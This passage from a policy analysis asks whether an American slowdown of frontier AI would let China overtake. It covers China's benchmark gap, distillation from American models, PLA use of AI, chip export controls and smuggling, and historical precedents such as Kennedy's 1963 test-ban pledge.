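An American slowdown would also slow Chinese laboratories if they get most of their progress from American ones, but it would let them overtake the American laboratories if they would make most of that progress anyway. This dependence matters to the PLA too, since it mostly adapts what Chinese companies build. The current gap between the two countries' models doesn't show how large the dependence is, though people on both sides tend to argue from it. A country can be six months behind because it copies well or because it does good research with fewer chips.

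### How far behind China is

Studies usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding when an American model first scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the institute's own tests, which included 70 short hacking tasks and attacks on simulated company networks. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) rates Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced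 in July, on two general indexes.

| Source and date | Chinese model | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General, weighted towards agents and coding | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General, adjusted for each test's difficulty | 4.4–5.3 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
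| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 (93 days) |

The hacking gap has narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months for most of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has stayed about the same since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities.

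Much of the spread in the table comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the index on which Kimi K3 looks almost level. scaling01 suspects that these are easy to train for, because developers can see what the tests measure. The other index, Epoch AI's, uses a statistical model to estimate how much ability an AI needs to pass each test.

Private benchmarks also show larger gaps than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Estimates for DeepSeek's V4 differ in a similar way. DeepSeek's own paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put the model about three to six months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and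 Innovation put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, and found in private testing that it did worse than DeepSeek's paper suggested. The larger figure deserves more weight because a developer can't train for questions it has never seen, although an American agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese models.

Release dates add another error, because companies can have models well before they release them. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back their best models when Kimi K3 appeared. Most of these measurements also compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. For now that makes little difference, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. (Raschka put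 Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind.) It would matter if Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, and in April Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward this.

All the figures in the table measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. Planning a slowdown requires knowing how long China will take to match what the United States has already built, which can be much longer if the United States has just made a large advance. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, but scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview only in late December, 8.6 months after that model's release.

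On the same index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates of the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap might reach nine months. Six months is a reasonable round estimate for December 2026, though three or nine would also be defensible.

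### What a follower can take

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, does not take a huge amount of data. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably by less than the roughly tenfold compute disadvantage many Chinese companies face.

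Distilled models lose more ability on hard tasks than on easy ones. R1 scored 97% on a standard set of mathematics problems and 80% on a harder competition exam. A very small model distilled from it scored 84% on the standard set but only 29% on the exam. Distillation also doesn't transfer all of a model's reasoning ability. To get the rest, developers usually have to train their own model through large-scale trial and error, which requires their own chips and engineering.

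Followers learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs and from knowing that somebody has succeeded, which saves them the effort of finding out whether the goal is possible. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several laboratories had their own versions within months, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information.

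Epoch AI doubts that this kind of learning closes much of the gap, partly because American companies also read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

American open-weight models used to be another important source. PLA researchers adapted a Meta model for intelligence work in 2024. They have less reason to use American models now that stronger Chinese ones are free.

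As Parrack warned, theft could close the gap overnight. The thief would then start to fall behind again unless it could use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

### What military researchers copied

At the end of July, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation had compiled most of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases with military links. Reuters found that researchers connected to the PLA widely use distillation, including from the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

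One paper came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

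Sunny Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers for Jamestown, thinks the researchers want the models' reasoning steps more than their answers, because reasoning is harder to teach. They hope to transfer that reasoning to small systems for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

The review is good evidence that Chinese military researchers copy from American models, but that does not mean an American slowdown would delay them. The Beijing unit's 2025 paper used a model that OpenAI had released in 2022. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model when it came out in 2024. Researchers who can get what they need from models of that age would be little affected by a delay in next year's models. The review's most obviously military examples, in which PLA institutions shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones and a target-recognition model to fit on tactical hardware, mention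 no American model, and developers also routinely use distillation to shrink their own software.

A slowdown could affect the PLA much more through the general-purpose models it gets from Chinese companies, especially in hacking, where old models are less useful.

### How much of China's progress is its own

The House Homeland Security and China committees concluded in their November report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The chairmen's foreword cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest outputs. It also accuses American companies of helping to supply training data for Chinese models. China rejects such accusations and argues that American companies have done similar things.

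Chinese laboratories almost certainly distil American models. How much they gain is less clear, and "much" could mean a third of their progress or nearly all of it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did not think this was the only explanation for their progress.

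Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, had similarly told the House China committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but could improve a model only to a limited extent. He also gave examples of original Chinese work. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the step in which a model works out which earlier words matter to the next one, that needs less computation, and Zhipu then adopted it. Moonshot designed another form that handles up to a million tokens at once with far less memory. It also built a model that stores each parameter in only four bits, so that it runs on less hardware.

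American researchers recognise these as real advances. But all of them make models cheaper, which a country short of chips badly needs, and none gave models a new kind of ability. Epoch AI points out that most of the innovations that did, such as reasoning models, came from the American companies with the most compute.

The Trump administration accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which Moonshot denied. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", because the model's strength came from scaling up in well-known areas such as data, architecture and tools. If this is right, it weakens the committees' finding, but Moonshot still relied partly on American companies, which had done much to show which of those areas were worth scaling.

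scaling01 noticed that on one index the leading Chinese laboratories have advanced faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute and worse models to help with their research. Distillation could explain that. So could the greater ease of following a path someone else has found, or the fact that scaling01 picked out the two Chinese laboratories whose bets had paid off.

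### Two followers, both six months behind

A simple model like Gan's, in which a follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy, shows why the gap can't settle the argument. Suppose the leader normally makes one month of progress a month, so its speed is 1. The follower's speed is

*o* + *c* × *g*,

where *o* is its own rate, meaning the speed it would manage if it could learn nothing from the leader, *g* is the gap in months of progress, and *c* is the extra speed it gets from each month of gap.

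When the leader moves at full speed, the gap settles at (1 − *o*) / *c* months, the point where both countries move at the same speed. A dependent follower with *o* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1 settles 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 months behind, and so does a self-reliant one with *o* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.05, since 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. Nobody could tell the two apart from today's gap, but they would respond differently if the leader halved its speed.

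| Time since the leader slowed to half speed | Lead over the dependent follower | Lead over the self-reliant follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 12 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 18 months | 1.8 months | Almost none |
| 24 months | 1.5 months | About 1 month behind |
| Long run | 1 month | Falls further behind |

The dependent follower settles one month behind the leader and moves at half its old speed, so the slowdown slows both equally. The self-reliant follower overtakes the leader after about 18 months.

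The two cases look almost the same for the first six months. The difference between a lead of 3.7 months and one of 3.4 is far smaller than the spread among measurements of the real gap. A government that planned to slow down, watch the gap and speed up again if its rival proved self-reliant would therefore get very little warning at first. Even after a year, it would have to distinguish a lead of 2.5 months from one of 1.5.

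If the leader keeps a steady speed *s* above the follower's own rate *o*, its lead settles at (*s* − *o*) / *c* months. If its speed is below that rate, it eventually loses its lead, as in Gan's model. The follower's own rate matters less if the leader stops altogether. The dependent follower would then catch up in about nine months and the self-reliant one in about seven.

Nobody has measured China's own rate, and estimates made for other purposes imply very different values. In Gan's model of the race, copying supplies 81% of a follower's initial progress, which would put *o* at 0.19 and make half speed quite safe. Parrack estimates that an American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with an equally good model, which would put *o* at about 0.53. That is just above half speed, so with a six-month gap the Chinese laboratory would overtake after roughly three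 years. A small error in the estimate could change whether it overtook at all.

The model also treats the follower's own rate as fixed. Better AI researchers would raise it and a shortage of chips would lower it, so a slowdown that was safe in its first year might no longer be safe in its third.

### How to find out China's own rate

One way to estimate this dependence is to measure how quickly the gap between the United States and China returns to its usual size after a sudden American advance. In the model, the speed of this recovery depends only on *c*. Half of the extra gap disappears in about seven months if *c* is 0.1, and in about 14 months if *c* is 0.05. Researchers could then use *c* and the usual gap to work out *o*. A fast recovery would suggest that China depends heavily on the United States, although newspapers would probably report it as a sign of Chinese strength.

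Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was a leap of this kind. If scaling01's trend for Chinese models as a whole holds, they will match its general ability in March 2027, 11 months after its release. In hacking, Zhipu came close in only about five months, at least in building complete attack tools. One leap can't show how much foreign progress depends on the leading country, because a Chinese laboratory might happen to make its own discovery at the same time.

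Models that American companies keep to themselves are a second source of evidence, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release, so Zhipu's quick progress more likely came from its own work or from knowing that such a model was possible. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Zhipu could have had about three months to learn from Fable 5. An ability that no American company sold in any form would provide much better evidence.

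Researchers could also use the crackdown on distillation to estimate how much distillation helps. If American companies succeeded in cutting off the six accused companies, researchers could compare them with Chinese rivals that had similar amounts of compute but had never relied on distillation. Any extra slowdown among the accused companies would show roughly how much distillation had contributed to their progress. The test would fail if the accused companies found new proxies or could distil the Chinese rivals' models instead.

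Laboratories' spending is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't build their models just by copying a known method. But some of those experiments may be attempts to reproduce American results, and a slowdown would make that work less useful.

The most useful evidence for a government deciding on a slowdown would be a series of new abilities that appeared first in China and that American companies then had to copy. A few such cases might be luck. If they became common, China's own rate would have to be close to 1, and the United States would soon lose its lead even under a mild slowdown.

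### If distillation became impossible

American companies are already sharing information to stop distillation. They could also hide their models' reasoning steps and sell their best models only to vetted customers. Suppose these measures halved *c* for both followers without changing the followers' own rates.

If the leader kept going at full speed, its lead over either follower would grow from six months towards 12. This would take years, so a government that wanted a larger lead before slowing down would have to act early. If the leader slowed to half speed at once, it would end up two months ahead of the dependent follower instead of one. The self-reliant follower would still overtake it, after about 22 months instead of 18. Waiting a year before slowing down would increase that to about 27 months.

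If the leader slowed to half speed, the self-reliant follower would catch up even if all copying ended. Moving at 0.7 against the leader's 0.5, it would close a six-month gap in 30 months. The dependent follower, at 0.4, would fall further behind every month.

These figures assume that cutting a laboratory off from American outputs doesn't change how it works. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories put so much effort into efficiency largely because they had to, and losing American outputs might likewise push them to do more research of their own. If halving *c* also raised the dependent follower's own rate from 0.4 to 0.55, a leader at half speed would lose its lead in a little over three years, whereas it would have kept a one-month lead indefinitely if it had not restricted distillation.

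## How far export controls reach foreign militaries

A follower's own progress depends heavily on how many chips it has, and the United States can limit that number by law. American companies design the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese factories that make most of them rely on American equipment and software. Export controls are therefore the main way one country's rules affect AI development abroad. Few other countries have this power. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories can't easily replace, and South Korea makes most of the memory, but a country such as Canada that slowed down alone would have little to withhold.

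### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their performance. It scores each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence to be exported to China.

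Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work, but they determine whether a country can make the chips it can't buy. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines and repeat the printing steps, which is slower and spoils more chips.

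American export law normally covers goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made entirely abroad if American technology, software or equipment helped to make them. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, TSMC needs an American licence to make a powerful AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Enforcement still depends on foreign governments. In June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

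The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence even for many goods that others can buy freely. Separate rules restrict sales to military users. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, has been on the Entity List since 2001.

Renting chips was the largest legal gap in the export controls. A Chinese company could use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without bringing any into China. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not intend a forbidden use.

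### From October 2022 to November 2026

The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes American policy as a steady expansion "in fits and starts".

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to chips, such as Nvidia's A800, designed to fall just below the first ones |
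| December 2024 | Added the fast memory that AI chips need, and widened the foreign direct product rule |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which it said in May it would not enforce |
| April to July 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, then relented |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200 case by case |
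| November 2026 | Restricted chips for overseas data centres that rent to Chinese companies |

The January 2026 rule loosened the controls more than any other change. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. The rule still excludes military users, and it caps sales of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

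Under that last condition, China could buy 500,000 H200s if Nvidia had shipped a million to American customers. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so those chips would equal more than half the computing power that Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. Actual sales have been slow, partly because Beijing discourages them.

The November rule closes much of the rental gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that will rent out a "significant" amount of compute to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to chips. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,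 where the bureau sees an unusual risk of smuggling, also need a licence unless they are going to an American company. The bureau justifies these requirements partly by what a powerful model could do for a foreign military, including weapons design and cyberattacks.

"Significant" means a total score above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. At a typical training speed, that many chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than a century to reach 10²⁷. The rule is therefore well suited to stopping frontier training. It limits smaller jobs much less, and a company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres to run experiments or serve customers. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so nobody can measure its effects yet.

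### How short of chips China is

Most advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so customs records give a rough idea of where they go. Epoch AI used these records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

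For frontier AI, a ratio of about seven to one between the United States and China is a better guide than Chinese figures, which make the gap look smaller. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who gave China 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%, but he may have been counting ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

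Huawei can't close this gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips with that of 23 million H100s. Even at the top of the estimated range, Huawei's chips would provide 6% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

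Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use foreign memory that China stockpiled or smuggled, and another 750,000 will use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The estimate depends on assumptions about factories that outsiders can't inspect, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of several to change the conclusion.

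Chinese developers have complained of the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Both men had something to gain from complaining, because a shortage excuses falling behind and helps to win state support. But their complaints contradict Beijing's message that the controls have failed, and they fit the production figures.

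Until recently, Chinese companies also trained almost all their models on foreign chips. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

### Smuggling and location checks

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which Epoch AI had to guess partly from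 research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

Nvidia produces so much more than Huawei that even a small amount of smuggling matters a great deal. If 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output reached China illegally, it would slightly exceed Huawei's entire output that year. Export controls therefore have to be enforced very well before Chinese production limits Chinese AI.

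Members of Congress from both parties support the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill that would require exported AI chips to have some way to confirm their location. Timing a chip's replies to a server, as treaty inspectors might, would be enough to catch many smugglers. A chip in Malaysia could reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, but one in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25. If thousands of chips sold to a Malaysian company failed the test, the American government could block further sales to that company.

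Location checks would not help with the chips already in China, and older chips may lack the features the checks need. The checks also would not reveal a Chinese customer renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it is supposed to be. Location checks therefore work best together with rules on renting.

### What the PLA gets from American chips

The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes an analysis of more than 3,800 military tenders in which PLA units and academies asked for specific chips 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half the requests were for two American chips, Nvidia's A100 and A800.

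Researchers at Georgetown's CSET found hundreds of similar requests dated between 2023 and 2026. McFaul and Bresnick give examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. A year earlier, a PLA unit had asked for ten million hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide A100s or the older V100s.

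The PLA also benefits indirectly from American chips, because many of the Chinese models it requests, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed hardware. One request in 2025 was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another was for a system to analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies would also slow the PLA, because it deploys their models.

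This evidence can't show how many American chips the PLA has or how much it depends on them. Many of the requests require Chinese technology, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that the PLA couldn't rely on American chips because of the security risk. Huang had a financial interest in selling chips, and the requests show that the PLA does want American ones. However, they don't disprove his claim that it could manage without them.

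Chips still reach organisations that American export controls are most meant to exclude. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $125,000), according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Its cybersecurity school had also rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months at about $63,000 apiece, or roughly $1.50 per chip per hour, which an ordinary university department can afford. C4ADS, an American research group that studies illicit trade, found in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in six and a half months. Some had hidden the chips in large orders for other equipment.

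### The case against the controls

Critics of the controls can cite these small purchases as evidence for their case. A military needs few chips compared with a company that trains frontier models. If a thousand PLA laboratories each wanted the computing power of 16 H100s, they would need less than 2% of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing could order Huawei to supply them first, and the shortage would then fall on companies, students and hospitals.

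This argument is right about the chips that the PLA uses directly, because no plausible control will leave a large country's army without a few thousand processors. But Huawei makes far too few chips for several Chinese companies to train and run models on the American scale, and giving the army priority leaves those companies with slightly fewer. The controls can therefore weaken the PLA's best models even if it has the chips to run them.

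Some evidence also supports Ding's warning that the controls may push China to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production has grown as American controls have tightened. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips. Each new customer gives Huawei more money for research and more programmers who know its software, and takes both away from Nvidia.

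China was subsidising its chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the following year. In 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington allowed its sale, so selling China more chips would not necessarily persuade it to stay dependent on American ones. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy inferior local chips, which is a real drawback. But money and willing customers can't replace the advanced lithography machines China lacks. Epoch AI expects China to have no advanced lithography of its own until after 2030, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

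If that forecast holds, the controls will remain useful for several more years. They could support a slowdown that started in 2027, but by 2035 China might no longer need American chips.

China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radar, night-vision equipment and ammunition. Washington later extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Soon after, in October 2025, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for missiles, drones and fighter jets. Trump and Xi met later that month, and both governments suspended these measures for a year.

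Retaliation thus won China relief from an American rule aimed at front companies that help blacklisted buyers. A long enough embargo on rare earths could also slow American weapons production more directly than chip controls slow the PLA. However, the retaliation hasn't made Washington give up on export controls, since the rule on overseas data centres followed about a year later.

### Slowing and redirecting

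Export controls have not stopped military AI in China or anywhere else. Buyers linked to the Chinese military still get the chips they want, and much of the AI that armies need runs on processors that nobody can track. Russia's V2U drone carried a small Nvidia computer despite the broad American ban on sending electronics to Russia.

There is better evidence that export controls slow military AI development abroad than that they stop it. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress in November 2026 that the controls were keeping China's military behind. But the commission has long favoured a hard line on China, and AsiaOne cites a Reuters review that found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion using restricted Nvidia chips. The commission's conclusion is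 still plausible for software that depends on frontier models, such as cyberattack tools, but it is unlikely to be true of drone guidance or image recognition.

Nobody has measured the delay. Under Parrack's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a country that lost a third of its compute would do research about 18% more slowly. Perfect enforcement against smuggling would have removed roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. If the controls as a whole have halved China's compute, its research is about 29% slower than it would have been. These delays are noticeable but far from a halt, and copying from American models may make up for some of them.

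The controls have also redirected Chinese AI development. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress partly because of the constraints they face and partly because of government policy. The efficient designs that Chan described suit an army that runs its models on isolated networks or in vehicles. Some of this shift may therefore help the PLA, even though the chip shortage delays the most capable models.

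### Why controls and a slowdown may need each other

A domestic slowdown is much riskier if the rival can get more chips while it lasts. The table shows what happens to the two invented followers if the leader slows to half speed just as a change in export controls alters their supply of chips. Both followers are six months behind, and their own rates of progress before the change are 0.4 and 0.7 of the leader's normal speed. The results are calculated under the assumptions that a follower's own rate rises with the square root of its compute and that its ability to copy stays the same.

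| Follower's compute | Dependent follower (own rate 0.4) | Self-reliant follower (own rate 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | Stays about 2 months behind | Draws almost level but never overtakes |
| Unchanged | Stays about 1 month behind | Overtakes after about 18 months |
| Doubled | Overtakes after about 23 months | Overtakes after about 10 months |

Doubling the chip supply would let even the dependent follower overtake the leader. A government that slowed its own companies while approving large sales of H200s abroad would undo the slowdown.

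A slowdown could also create pressure to sell chips to China. If American laboratories had to cut their research, they might order fewer chips, and Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for permission to sell to Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule allows H200 exports only if American buyers have enough chips, and that condition is easier to meet when American demand falls. A slowdown law would therefore need to settle the export rules in advance, or direct the spare chips towards safety research and serving American customers.

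Export controls achieve less while American companies keep advancing quickly. They limit the research that a Chinese laboratory can do for itself, but each new American model gives it a better model to imitate. If the aim is to gain time for safety, a country gains little if it uses the whole delay to build more dangerous models of its own. Opponents of a slowdown would answer that the aim is to stay ahead, and that the controls help with that even without a slowdown.

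The two policies also need many of the same enforcement tools. Enforcing the November rule requires data centres to find out who really owns the companies that rent large amounts of compute from them. Enforcing an American cap on research compute would require similar records for American customers, plus a way to tell what they were using the chips for.

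## What rivals did when one country held back first

Export controls limit a rival's options, but the rival would still choose how to respond if the leading country slowed down. No country has slowed frontier AI development first to see how rivals respond, but several have stopped testing other military technologies or given up weapons before a rival had agreed to do the same. Some of the rivals followed, some refused, and one signed a treaty and then violated it.

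### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known theory of how one country can begin reducing tension with a rival. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were too suspicious to accept each other's proposals, so one of them should act first on a small scale.

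The country announces a modest concession in advance and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. The rival must be able to verify this. The country invites a response without dictating what it should be, and takes a few more small steps even if the first reply is cool. It keeps enough force to defend itself. The next step can be bigger if the rival reciprocates, but if the rival takes advantage, the country responds firmly to that move.

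The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* describes the hoped-for result as a "tension-reduction race". It adds that if the strategy failed, the United States could reverse its steps without major harm to its security. Osgood's theory depends on this condition. It offers a low-risk way to find out whether a rival will reciprocate, but little guidance on a concession that might permanently end a country's lead.

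### Kennedy and atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech. Five days after the speech, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers, which were already being replaced by missiles.

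The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a crisis hotline ten days after the speech. On 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, less than two months after the speech.

Each side could check the other's restraint from a distance, because aircraft can collect the radioactive debris that an atmospheric explosion releases. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States wanted. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for these inspections.

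The strongest example in favor of holding back first is President Kennedy's 1963 pledge not to resume atmospheric nuclear tests unless another country did. But Kennedy gave up little. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and both it and the Soviet Union went on to test hundreds of weapons underground. In the same speech, Kennedy announced talks in Moscow that Khrushchev had already accepted, so the pledge alone doesn't explain the Limited Test Ban Treaty. China refused to sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere the next year.

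In an earlier pause, the three powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, counts 59 Soviet tests that year, all within three months, and ten American ones. The Soviet Union could not have prepared so many tests overnight, so a rival can observe a pause while preparing for its end.

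### Gorbachev's test moratorium

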